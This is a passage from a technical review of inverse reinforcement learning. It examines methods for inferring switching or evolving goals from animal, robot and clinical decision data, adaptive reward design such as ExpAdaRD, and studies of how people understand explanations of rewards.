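Least squares can solve these linear equations without the slow trial-and-error fitting that maximum-entropy IRL requires. The commuter's decision has no later steps, so for "relax" μ is ln 0.83 = −0.19 for the park and ln 0.17 = −1.77 for the road, a difference of about 1.59. The equations determine only this difference. The usual least-squares solution splits it evenly, giving the park 0.79 and the road −0.79, so the negative reward doesn't show that the commuter dislikes the road.

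Finally, PRISM adjusts the network by gradient descent so that its probabilities move towards the shares. In the maze experiment, it also penalised changes in the network's output between neighbouring steps, which discourages rapid switching. The cycle then repeats. The maze data took about 140 rounds, or five minutes on a laptop's graphics chip.

The commuter's case also shows that this procedure can't establish by itself that there are two goals. If the five park mornings and five road mornings come in no particular order, one commuter with no preference explains them exactly as well as two intentions do. Telling these explanations apart requires a pattern over time, such as a week of park mornings followed by a week of road mornings.

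### How well PRISM predicts

On held-out recordings from the maze, PRISM had a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the two-location version of SWIRL. This means PRISM gave the mouse's actual moves a geometric mean probability of about 52%, compared with about 48% for SWIRL. With only one intention, PRISM's log-likelihood fell to −0.87, or a probability of about 42%.

The lead over SWIRL may not be real. In this experiment, the network's input at each step included the action taken at that step. The model combines the network's output with the policies to give the probability of that same action, so the prediction could draw on the action itself. For example, when the commuter enters the park, the network can select "relax", which gives that action a probability of 0.8. When the commuter is on the road, it can select "hurry", which gives 0.9. Without the current action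 as input, even the correct model can give only 0.45 and 0.55. The penalty on rapid switching limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. A fair test would give the network only earlier actions.

The recovered policies are easier to judge. One leads along the main corridor to the water, one towards the entrance from all over the maze, and one has no clear destination. Sheng and colleagues write that these match the goals that DIRL and SWIRL both found, but DIRL found no exploration goal in the thirsty mice, and its "explore" map came from the other group of mice. Sheng and colleagues also didn't run DIRL or HIQL on the longer recordings, so nobody has compared all four models on equal terms.

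Sheng and colleagues tested whether memory matters in a simulated grid where the true mechanism was known. The agent heads for the far corner but can switch goals when it hits barriers. To model growing frustration, its probability of switching after c barriers is 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the count returns to zero after a switch. A memoryless chain can't represent this count. PRISM's estimated probability of switching rose with the hidden count, and its predictions were the best of the five methods tested, though HIQL was close behind.

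| Method | Error for reaching the corner | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One reward, inverse action-value iteration | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The errors measure how far the value of the recovered policy is from that of the true one. Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their own figures the single reward had a lower error for reaching the corner. PRISM's advantage over HIQL is also small for a task designed to make a memoryless model fail.

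The researchers also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. An existing image network described each camera frame, and a clustering algorithm sorted the frames into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. PRISM then divided the recordings into four intentions, which the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries looked consistent across objects and rooms. However, the evidence is a set of example recordings labelled by the researchers, who didn't ask anyone else to name the segments or mark the boundaries.

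### Who chooses the goals

The analyst has to choose the number of intentions, and prediction scores are of little help. On the robot data, PRISM's score improved from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because further intentions corresponded to brief gripper adjustments that they couldn't name. In the maze, the scores for three, four, five and six intentions were −0.65, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.52. Sheng and colleagues describe this as a plateau from four onwards and chose three, partly to match SWIRL. The HIQL study used two for the thirsty mice, based on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

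The researchers also chose the names for these goals. HIQL's "tired" intention and DIRL's home map both lead a mouse to the entrance, but "tired" also gives a reason, which the trajectories don't show. A mouse might equally go home because it feels safer there.

PRISM also needs a finite list of states and actions, and a known or estimated model of where each action leads. Sorting camera images into 2,048 groups provides a finite list of states but discards the fine detail that a dexterous robot would need. PRISM also requires complete recordings before it starts. In preliminary tests, a variant that could lead to live use predicted about as well as PRISM but gave less interpretable reward maps.

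Once fitted, all three models, including HIQL and SWIRL, are also limited to a fixed set of goals. If a mouse developed a new goal, the model would divide the mouse's steps among the old intentions until somebody refitted the rewards. Finding out whether a person's aims have changed would require a method that can tell a new goal from a return to an old one.

### Preferring few switches

Allowing the reward to change makes the usual ambiguity worse, because it now arises at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for every reward that fits a time-varying policy under the entropy model:

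rₜ(s, a) = ln πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(s′)].

Here νₜ(s) is the value of state s at time t, and any choice of these values gives a reward that fits the behaviour. A 50-step task on 25 squares has 50 × 25 = 1,250 values to choose. Setting them all to zero gives the reward ln πₜ(a | s), which only restates the behaviour and changes whenever it does.

Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the reward that switches least often. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each stretch of time as long as one unchanging reward can explain all of it. When no such reward exists, it marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest number of switches, since making each stretch as long as possible never forces an extra switch earlier in the task.

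The algorithm recovered all five switches in ten simulated tasks when given the agent's exact policy, but it needed a very large amount of data when given samples of behaviour instead. Agreement in the table measures how well the inferred stretches match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Trajectories | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
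| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the algorithm found too few switches, never too many. It needs many trajectories because it estimates the agent's choices separately for every square at every moment. Like DIRL, it assumes that all trajectories follow the same timetable.

SWIRL and PRISM can work with just 238 recordings because they assume that the same two or three goals keep recurring, so the clear segments they produce depend heavily on that assumption. PRISM's penalty on rapid switching is a milder form of the preference for few switches. A researcher who strengthens this penalty will get longer, tidier segments whether or not the animal's goals are that stable.

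Shehab and colleagues also tried restricting the reward at every moment to a weighted sum of as few maps as possible. DIRL also uses a weighted sum of maps, but it fixes their number in advance and requires the weights to change smoothly. When they tested the rewards in a grid with new walls, policies trained on the recovered reward predicted the true agent's behaviour almost as well as policies trained on the true reward (−1.252 against −1.250). DIRL scored −1.355 and a single fixed reward scored −1.324, so in this case a poorly estimated changing reward transferred worse than a fixed one.

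### Mixtures of movements

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour using motifs, patterns of movement that an animal can combine, instead of dividing it into separate segments. For example, a mouse grooming its side may be using a grooming motif and a turning motif at once, and a single label would miss one of them.

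The method learns the motifs φ(s, a) from how actions change the animal's state. It represents the Q-value at each moment as a weighted sum of motifs, Q = φ(s, a)·u(t), and several motifs can be active at once. For simple state spaces, subtracting the value of the next state from this Q-value gives a reward, much as in inverse action-value iteration.

On recordings of freely moving mice, the motif weights predicted people's labels for the behaviour more accurately than three other methods did. The maze data gave less support for mixtures. Wang and colleagues started with trajectories already divided into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, so they didn't test whether those goals blend. Most motifs served mainly one of the three goals. Body movements may blend while goals mostly alternate, in which case the two kinds of model describe different levels of behaviour.

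The maze study also shows how hard it is to check an inferred reward without knowing the true one. Wang and colleagues inferred a reward for each of the three kinds of behaviour and used it as a stand-in for the true one, because it led to policies that closely matched what the mice did. They then compared both the stand-in and the reward they recovered from the shared motifs with an idealised map, which has reward only at the port for water-seeking and only at home for home-seeking. Each had a correlation of about 0.4 with the idealised map. Two maps can resemble a third equally well without resembling each other, so these correlations don't show that the recovered rewards are right. The idealised map may also differ from what the mice find rewarding.

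### Comparing rewards with dopamine

Brain recordings offer a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used data from mice that explored an arena containing no food or water. Markowitz and colleagues had earlier divided the animals' behaviour into short units, such as grooming and sniffing, and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain involved in selecting movements. They also showed that a simulated agent rewarded with the recorded dopamine reproduced the way the mice switched from one unit to the next.

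Wu and colleagues asked whether the inference works in the other direction. They treated each of ten units as a state and the next unit as the action, and inferred rewards from 159 sequences without using the dopamine recordings. Because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition, their method infers a distribution of rewards for each transition instead of one number.

The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the average dopamine level. Methods that inferred a single number for each transition did somewhat worse, and a lopsided distribution did better than a symmetrical one. The researchers chose the lopsided shape because earlier work had found it in dopamine signals, so the resemblance in shape is not entirely independent evidence.

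A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred reward accounts for about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This is better than nothing for a quantity estimated from movements alone, but too weak to treat the inferred reward as a measure of the animal's motivation. It also isn't clear how high the correlation could be, because dopamine may not measure what a mouse wants, and even a correctly inferred reward could differ from the mouse's actual reward by potential shaping, which changes the correlation without changing the behaviour. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward. Their model also gives each mouse one unchanging set of reward distributions, so the result is not evidence about whether the animals' goals switch.

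## Agents that are still learning

Behaviour can also change while the goal stays the same, because the agent is still learning. Suppose the commuter has just moved to the area and wrongly assumes that the park path runs past a building site. As before, each minute of travel costs 0.5 and quiet is worth 2.39, but the commuter thinks the path has only a 6.4% chance of being quiet. The expected reward for the park is then −3 + 0.064 × 2.39 = −2.85, against −2 for the road, and the Boltzmann model gives a 30% probability of choosing the park. After a few trips the commuter knows that the path is quiet, and the probability rises to 80%.

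A method that assumes the commuter knew this all along will misinterpret the change. Suppose the commuter takes the park on three of the first ten mornings and on eight of ten later mornings. If the method holds the penalty per minute fixed, it will estimate the reward for quiet at 0.15 and then at 2.39, wrongly implying that the commuter has come to value quiet more. A method that looks for switching intentions might find a "hurry" goal followed by a "relax" goal. Both accounts fit the choices as well as the true one, because the choices depend only on the reward for quiet multiplied by the believed chance of getting it.

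The accounts make different predictions. If a neighbour had mentioned on the first morning that the path was quiet, a commuter who already valued quiet would have switched to the park at once, and one who didn't care would have carried on as before. Without that tip, the commuter can only discover the quiet by walking through the park, so learning should also follow park trips, whereas a change of taste could come after a month of commuting by road.

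### Beliefs that change while the weights stay fixed

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, use this kind of evidence to infer how a decision-maker's beliefs evolve. A contextual bandit is a series of separate choices. The agent sees the features of each option, picks one and receives a reward, and the choice doesn't affect which options come next. In their model, the agent doesn't know how rewarding each feature is. At every step, it does the following:

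1. It sees a list of features x[a] for each option a.
2. It draws a set of weights ρ from its current belief, a normal distribution over possible weights.
3. It picks an option with probability proportional to exp(α ρ·x[a]), where α sets how consistent its choices are.
4. It receives the reward ρ*·x[a] plus random noise, where ρ* is the list of true weights, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

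The true weights ρ* never change. With one feature, a belief with mean m and variance v, and noise of variance σ², the update is

new mean = (m/v + r x/σ²) / (1/v + x²/σ²),

where r is the reward received. Suppose the commuter starts with m = 0 and v = 1, the noise has variance 1, and every quiet trip happens to yield exactly 2.39. The mean belief about the value of quiet rises to 1.20 after one park trip, 1.59 after two and 2.15 after nine. On a morning by road x is 0, so the belief stays where it was. The order of the trips therefore matters, which helps an observer to distinguish learning from a change of taste.

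The observer sees the options and the choices but not the rewards, the beliefs or the sampled weights. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true weights and the initial belief. It then generates many sequences of rewards and sampled weights that could have produced the observed choices, adjusts the guess to make those sequences more likely, and repeats. This produces estimates of the true weights, which the agent is still learning, and of how the agent's beliefs move towards them over time.

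A second version drops the Bayesian update and assumes only that the mean belief takes small random steps from one decision to the next. This version can follow an agent that learns in an unexpected way, but it no longer estimates fixed true weights. It outputs weights that drift over time, much like the weights that researchers fitted to mice in a maze. Calling this drift "learning" is an interpretation, since a slow change of goal would produce the same curves.

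### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to American records of patients who registered for a liver transplant between 1995 and 2020. They sampled 2,500 donated livers and used the model to explain why each recipient was chosen over two other patients on the waiting list. The model used eight features, such as age, weight difference and blood-type mismatch. They measured each feature's importance by its share of the total size of the weights.

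The results matched several known events. In 2002 the transplant system introduced the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease by

9.57 ln(creatinine) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin).

Creatinine reflects kidney function, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes. Creatinine and INR were among the least important features in 2000 and became much more important in the following years. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, when doctors were increasingly using exceptions to the score, and rose again from 2015, when a new rule capped the exceptions. The algorithm had no information about these dates. Bilirubin gained importance only from about 2008, which Hüyük and colleagues tentatively attribute to its smaller weight in the score.

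This is good evidence that a few readable curves can reveal a change in practice, but weaker evidence about beliefs. Doctors may have followed the new score because the rules required it, without changing their minds about which patients would benefit most. The eight features also leave out waiting time, which the paper describes as the dominant consideration before 2002. Some of the apparent changes could therefore come from fitting curves to early decisions without including the main reason for them. Hüyük and colleagues warn that users should state in advance which changes they expect, because fitting the curves and then looking for explanations would be invalid. By that standard, their explanation for bilirubin is only a suggestion.

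They tested accuracy with simulated decision-makers who chose between real patients. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs, summed over the eight weights.

| Simulated decision-maker | One fixed reward | Five separate fits | Bayesian version | Random-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.294 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by Bayes' rule | 0.206 | 0.369 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
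| Jumps to the true weights halfway | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Approaches them steadily | 0.165 | 0.289 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Approaches them, then slips back | 0.154 | 0.292 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Dividing the record into five periods and fitting each one separately did worse than assuming no change, since each fit had only a fifth of the data. Both new versions avoid this by sharing information between neighbouring decisions. However, they are only slightly better than a single fixed reward in the last two rows. In a further test, the simulated doctors switched abruptly from waiting time to the MELD score and back. Hüyük and colleagues report that the random-step version was the most accurate, but its error of 0.308 was effectively tied with the 0.310 of a method that searches for sudden changes.

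The Bayesian version can also estimate weights that the agent has not finished learning. For the agent that learned by Bayes' rule, its error in estimating the true weights was 0.149, compared with 0.224 for a method that assumed the agent had finished learning. A method that assumes later choices earn more than earlier ones had a much larger error of 1.463. That assumption can fail because later patients may be sicker and have worse results even if the decisions are no worse.

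### When a learner is more informative than an expert

Learning makes preferences harder to infer, but it can also provide evidence that settled behaviour lacks. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine a person who chooses between two actions. One yields an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the outcomes are swapped. If that probability is one half, the actions are equivalent. An expert knows this and chooses at random, so an observer cannot infer which fruit the expert prefers. A beginner who happens to get an apple and then repeats the same action probably liked the apple.

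The same effect can separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which a settled Boltzmann agent's demonstrations cannot do, however many there are. In the traveller example, the simple reward gives nothing for stepping onto the bridge and the shaped reward gives 9. A beginner whose estimates all start at zero will want to repeat the step if it receives 9, but has no reason to if it receives 0. Giles and Chan tested this with four shaped versions of one reward. After watching a fairly consistent learner for up to 500 trajectories, the observer became almost certain which version was true, whereas watching a settled agent gave it no information.

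But the observer in this test knew the learner's starting estimates. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping a reward has the same effect on this kind of learner as changing its starting estimates. A learner with the simple reward that started out expecting an extra 10 from being on the bridge would behave just like one with the shaped reward. An observer who doesn't know the starting estimates therefore again can't tell which of the two rewards the learner has.

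In less contrived settings, the advantage depended on how consistent the agent was. Giles and Chan used a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards and measured how much the demonstrations reduced the observer's uncertainty. A learner could be more informative than a settled agent when both often chose badly, but the settled agent was more informative when both chose carefully. In small, randomly generated problems, each trajectory from a learner carried less information than one from a settled agent, but 200 trajectories from a learner carried more in total. A settled agent's trajectories repeatedly give information about the best route, while a learner's show how it reacts to many different outcomes, including poor ones that an expert would avoid.

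These gains require the observer to know that the agent is learning. When the observer wrongly assumed that the agent in the grid had finished learning, the probability it gave to the true reward barely rose above its initial 4%, even after 181 trajectories. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Wrong assumptions about how the agent learns caused less error. One test varied a setting of the learning rule from 0, where the learner relies on its current estimates of later states, to 1, where it waits to see the whole outcome. When the true setting was 0.5, any assumption between 0 and 0.8 gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20%. All the learners were simulated, so it remains unclear how closely these rules resemble human learning.

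### Inferring a reward from each improvement

A learner's changes are even more useful when the observer knows the rule behind them. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the agent uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that follows. If a simple REINFORCE learner takes the park with probability p and receives a reward r, its log-odds of taking the park again change by

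α × r × (1 − p),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose α = 0.1, p = 0.5 and the log-odds rise by 0.1. The reward must then have been 2. An observer who can see how the policy changes can in this way work out what caused the change.

An observer sees the agent's actions but not its policy. A single trajectory gives only a rough idea of the policy behind it, and the policy has changed by the next one. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive trajectories into bundles and fit one policy to each bundle, which they call bundle behaviour cloning. A neural network then learns a reward that would explain the differences between successive policies.

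A larger bundle provides more data but mixes together policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on the average squared error of the fitted policy:

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)².

B is the number of trajectories in a bundle, T the number of steps in each, ε the largest change between consecutive policies, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ a small allowed chance of failure. As bundles grow, the middle term shrinks and the other two increase. With the experiment's settings (B = 15 and γ = 0.999), the left-hand term alone is about 56,000ε. The error cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The guarantee shows why bundle size matters but gives little indication of how well the method works in practice.

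The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties elsewhere. From 5,000 trajectories, the method recovered the location of the goal and the squares on the best route. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, about the same as the 57.5 earned by the original agent. The general shape of the reward was visible after 750 trajectories, long before the agent had finished training. Estimates varied most on squares the agent rarely visited. Accuracy also depended on the network the observer used to imitate the agent. When that network had twice as many hidden units as the agent's own, the score was only 46.9.

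Sivakumar and colleagues built on earlier work by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, whose theory required the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Dropping that requirement makes the method more flexible, but the reward becomes a neural network, which people can read only because its values can be shown as colours on a map of 49 squares. The method also requires the agent's learning algorithm and learning rate. These may be available for a machine, but a person's learning rate can't be looked up.

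### How quickly an estimate should forget

The agent may be learning and its goal may be changing too, in which case the observer has to decide how quickly to discard old evidence. Many estimators revise their current estimate a little after each observation:

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (observation − old estimate).

The step size μ controls how quickly old observations lose influence on the estimate. If μ is 1/n at the nth observation, the estimate is the ordinary average, which gives every observation equal weight. The steps shrink towards zero, so new observations eventually hardly change the estimate. If μ is constant, the weight of an old observation is multiplied by 1 − μ at every step.

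Suppose the commuter takes the park route on 80% of mornings for 100 mornings, and on 30% after that. The table shows the average values that three estimators of this percentage would give after the change, assuming each had reached 80% before it. It also shows each estimator's typical random error before the change.

| Step size | 10 mornings after the change | 50 mornings after the change | Typical random error |
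|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 75% | 63% | 4 points, and falling |
| Constant, 0.1 | 47% | 30% | 9 points |
| Constant, 0.01 | 75% | 60% | 3 points |

The random error of a constant-step estimate never disappears. If the park probability is p, the variance of the estimate settles at p(1 − p)μ/(2 − μ), so a step of 0.1 is about as noisy as an average of 19 mornings. Around 80%, an error of 9 percentage points corresponds to roughly 0.6 units in the commuter's preference for the park, whose true value is 1.39. Someone who reads the reward every week would see the weights move even when the commuter had not changed. A smaller step would make the reward steadier but slower to show a real change. The random-step model of liver transplants requires the same compromise, because the analyst has to choose how large the steps in belief can be.

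*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses a constant step to track the reward of agents that are still learning. Each agent repeatedly adjusts a list of numbers θ, such as the settings of its policy, in the direction that appears to raise its expected return R(θ). An observer who sees θ before and after an adjustment can estimate the slope of R at that point.

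The observer's algorithm moves its own point, α, in the direction of the slopes it has observed, giving little weight to those observed far from α, and adds random noise so that α keeps exploring. In the long run, the time α spends near each setting is proportional to exp(βR), where β depends on the agents' step size. The logarithm of a histogram of α's positions therefore gives R, up to an unknown scale and an additive constant. This R is the return of a whole policy rather than a reward for individual states and actions, so readers cannot tell from it which events the agent values.

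With a constant step, α keeps moving and can adjust when R changes. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse a return function that jumps at random times, either more slowly than the algorithm, at about the same speed, or faster. If the jumps are slower, the histogram has time to settle between them. If the speeds are similar, the algorithm behaves like a random process whose rules keep switching. If the jumps are much faster, an observer is unlikely to recover more than an average of the different goals.

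The method also needs a great deal of data. In an example from Krishnamurthy's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), where θ has only two components and R stays fixed, the algorithm reproduced both peaks of R closely, but it used 100,000 agents that took 100 steps each. The book's main application is identifying the goals of an adversary's radar, which adjusts itself automatically, so an observer might be able to collect that much data.

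Slopes have a clear advantage over choice frequencies when an agent is still learning. If the agent improves but its goal stays the same, the slope at each setting also stays the same, so the estimate of R should not change. By contrast, the constant-step estimate of the commuter's habits would follow a rise from 30% to 80% whatever the cause.

### Redesigning a reward as the learner improves

A teacher who already knows what the learner should do instead has to adjust the reward so that the learner improves faster. Devidze describes an earlier system, ExpRD, that designs a reward once, without considering what the learner currently does. The reward must preserve the task, give useful guidance and be non-zero in only a few places. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) introduces ExpAdaRD, an adaptive version in which the teacher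 keeps redesigning the reward to suit the learner's current policy, within constraints. The teacher starts with the true reward and a target policy that does the task well. In the experiments, the teacher redesigned the reward every five episodes and the learner updated its policy every two.

One set of constraints preserves the task by requiring that no action in any state has a higher advantage under the new reward than under the true reward, with both advantages calculated for the target policy. If turning left has a true advantage of −2, its advantage under the new reward may be −2 or −5 but not −1. The teacher therefore cannot make a mistake look better than it is. Potential-based shaping always meets these constraints because it leaves advantages unchanged. If the target policy is optimal, it stays optimal under the new reward, and any policy that is optimal under the new reward is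 also optimal for the real task. The true reward also meets the constraints, so at least one valid reward always exists.

The other constraints keep the reward readable by making it a weighted sum of yes-or-no features. In one test environment, these features divide a grid into nine blocks of 3 × 3 squares plus the goal square. Each of the four actions has the same reward throughout a block, so the whole reward consists of 40 numbers. In the other environment, the features are five nodes of a small tree, which is like a reward tree except that a person chose the splits.

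### Measuring how much a reward will teach

The most direct measure of a reward's usefulness is how well the learner performs after training on it, but testing every candidate in this way would be slow. Devidze and colleagues worked out an approximation for a simple learner that takes one small step towards higher reward. If the learner looks only at immediate rewards, the informativeness of a reward R is

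I(R) = Σₛ μ_T(s) μ_L(s) Σₐ π_L(a | s)² × [Adv(s, a) − average Adv] × [R(s, a) − average R].

Here μ_T(s) and μ_L(s) measure how often the target policy and the learner visit state s, π_L is the learner's policy, and Adv is the true advantage under the target policy. Both averages are over the learner's choices in that state. The left-hand bracket is positive if an action is better than the learner's average, and the right-hand bracket is positive if the new reward for that action is higher than the learner's average. A reward scores well when the two brackets agree in states that both policies visit.

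Consider one state with two actions, where the true advantages are 0 and −2, the new rewards are +1 and −1, and both visit weights are 1. A learner that chooses at random has an average advantage of −1 and an average reward of 0, so

I = 0.5² × 1 × 1 + 0.5² × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5.

Once the learner takes the better action 90% of the time, the averages are −0.2 and 0.8, and

I = 0.9² × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1² × (−1.8) × (−1.8) ≈ 0.065.

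The same reward now teaches the learner much less. If the learner takes the better action with probability p, the formula in this example simplifies to 8p²(1 − p)², which is highest at 50% and the same at 10% as at 90%. The reward therefore scores as low for a learner that nearly always chooses the worse action as for one that nearly always chooses the better one. This makes sense for a short step of training, because a learner that rarely tries the better action gets few chances to be rewarded for it. But it also means that the teacher gives little weight to correcting some of the worst habits.

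For this state alone, the best reward would be the highest allowed value for the better action and the lowest for the other, whatever the learner's policy. Adaptation matters when several states share a reward. Suppose a block contains some squares where the learner should go up and others where it should go right. The same reward values apply to all of them, and the formula gives almost eight times as much weight to a square where the learner is undecided as to one where it already chooses correctly 90% of the time. As the learner masters some squares, the shared reward shifts towards favouring the correct action in the rest, as far as the constraints on the task allow.

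### Two navigation tasks and a theorem

Devidze and colleagues tested ExpAdaRD on two tasks where the true reward comes only at the end. In Room, the agent has to cross a grid of four rooms to a goal in the corner within 30 steps. In LineK, it moves along a line and has to pick up a key before going to the goal. They compared four rewards: the true one, one that met the constraints but was not designed to be informative, one from ExpRD, and the changing reward from ExpAdaRD.

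Learners reached good performance fastest with ExpAdaRD in both tasks. The gap was wider for a group of learners that started with different faults, such as often taking the wrong action at particular doorways. Adaptation should help most here, because a fixed reward cannot suit every fault. The paper presents the results as learning curves averaged over 40 runs in Room and 30 in LineK. The comparison with ExpRD is informative because the two rewards differed mainly in the measure of usefulness. The experiments did not include potential-based shaping, which could also have used the teacher's knowledge but would not generally produce a reward with the required readable structure.

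A theorem supports the method in a much simpler case. Each state-action pair has its own reward, within fixed limits, and there are no task or readability constraints. The learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, breaking ties at random. If the target policy is optimal, the learner reaches optimal behaviour within a number of rounds that grows at most linearly with the number of actions, regardless of the number of states.

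The proof works by elimination. Suppose the four actions in a state have advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −9. Their average is −3, so in the first round the teacher gives a low reward to the action with −9 and a high reward to the others. The learner drops that action, which raises the average of the remaining three to −1, so it drops the action with −2 next. After three rounds, only the best action is left.

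This result does not show that adapting the reward saves time, because a teacher could train the same learner in one round by giving a high reward to the best action and a low reward to the rest. The argument also has a gap, because the formula gives no weight to an action the learner never takes and so doesn't determine the reward for an action the learner has dropped. The proof keeps that reward low, but a high one would score equally well and bring the action back.

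### What the teacher has to supply

ExpAdaRD needs the true reward and a good target policy to start, so someone must already have solved the task, at least in simulation. The method therefore cannot be used to discover what people want. The target policy need not be perfect. According to Devidze and colleagues, the convergence result still holds if the policy's highest-rated actions are nearly optimal. Devidze also describes ExploRS, a method in which the agent learns its own reward signals without a teacher.

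A person also has to choose the blocks or tree nodes in advance. If a block combines squares that need very different guidance, no setting of its shared numbers will help them all. Devidze and colleagues suggest learning this structure automatically in future work. They also warn that a changing reward could make training unstable. The constraints guarantee that each version of the reward makes the right policy the best one, but a learner may not reach that policy while the reward keeps changing. Redesigning the reward every 100 episodes reduced the variation between runs without hurting overall performance, so frequent changes may be unnecessary.

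Frequent changes also make the reward harder to follow. The paper shows rewards from as late as episode 200,000. By then, a teacher who redesigns the reward every five episodes could have produced 40,000 versions, each with 40 numbers in Room. Nobody would read them all, and a person who has understood one version must read the next to know what the learner is now rewarded for. Someone who only wants to know what the agent is ultimately meant to do can read the true reward instead, since the constraints tie every version to it. The individual versions are more useful when someone wants to find out why a learner is stuck, or when the learner is a person, as in the educational games that Devidze and colleagues give as a possible application.

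## Explaining an inferred reward to people and correcting it

Most of the rewards in earlier sections have been judged readable only by the researchers who produced them. A stricter test is to show a reward to someone else and measure what that person can do with it. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, who study human–robot collaboration at MIT, have run several such tests. The practical reason for them, given in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), is that people can teach a robot more efficiently when they can see what it has misunderstood about a task.

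### Measuring understanding

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposes four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the real one. She tested them on people and found that they reflect two separate things: whether the person knows which features count and how much, and whether the person can work out what to do.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each kind. For feature ranking, people put the features in order of importance, and the score is the number of pairwise comparisons that their order shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B. The two orders agree that A beats B and that A beats C, but disagree about B and C, so the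 score is 2/4 = 0.5. For best demonstration, people carry out the task as well as they can, and the score is

1 − [R(best) − R(person)] / [R(best) − R(worst)],

where R is the true return. If the best path earns 6, the worst −4 and the person's 3, the score is 0.7.

### Full explanations and simplified ones

Researchers have explained rewards by listing features and weights, by grouping related features (an abstraction), by showing what an agent would do in various situations and by describing its choices in words. Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving all or nearly all of it raised participants' workload.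 Abstractions were the next most effective, and for complex rewards they were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

Sanneman's later experiments also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents they followed. Together, the experiments suggest the same trade-off between complete information and workload. She also found that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents, perhaps because each agent then had a simpler plan.

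In the earlier work, a person wrote the abstractions, but Sanneman, Tucker and Shah generated them automatically. Their method groups situations so that the groups predict the reward as accurately as possible for a given level of complexity. Complexity is the number of bits of information that a group label gives about the situation. The best prediction of a reward from its group is the group's average reward, and distortion is the average squared error of that prediction. Suppose four equally common situations have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1. The groups {1, 0.8} and {−0.6, −1} have averages of 0.9 and −0.8, and their distortion is 0.025. The groups {1, −0.6} and {0.8, −1} are just as complex, at 1 bit, but their distortion is 0.725, hardly better than the 0.75 from putting all four in one group.

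The researchers showed such groupings as heat maps of a 5 × 5 grid, with one to eight regions. They included bad groupings so that complexity and distortion could vary separately. The table gives rank correlations for 45 participants, who saw one grid where reward fell off smoothly from a single square and one where it was random.

| Relationship | Smooth grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
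| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

Some of the correlation with feature ranking is unavoidable, because people can't tell which of two regions is worth more if both are the same colour on the map. The weaker correlation with best demonstration is more informative, because people had to use the map to plan a path, but it did not hold in a second experiment, where the reward depended on colours and the maps were harder to read. Distortion is therefore a useful guide for designing explanations, but the explanations still need to be tested on readers.

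### Finding a fault by reading

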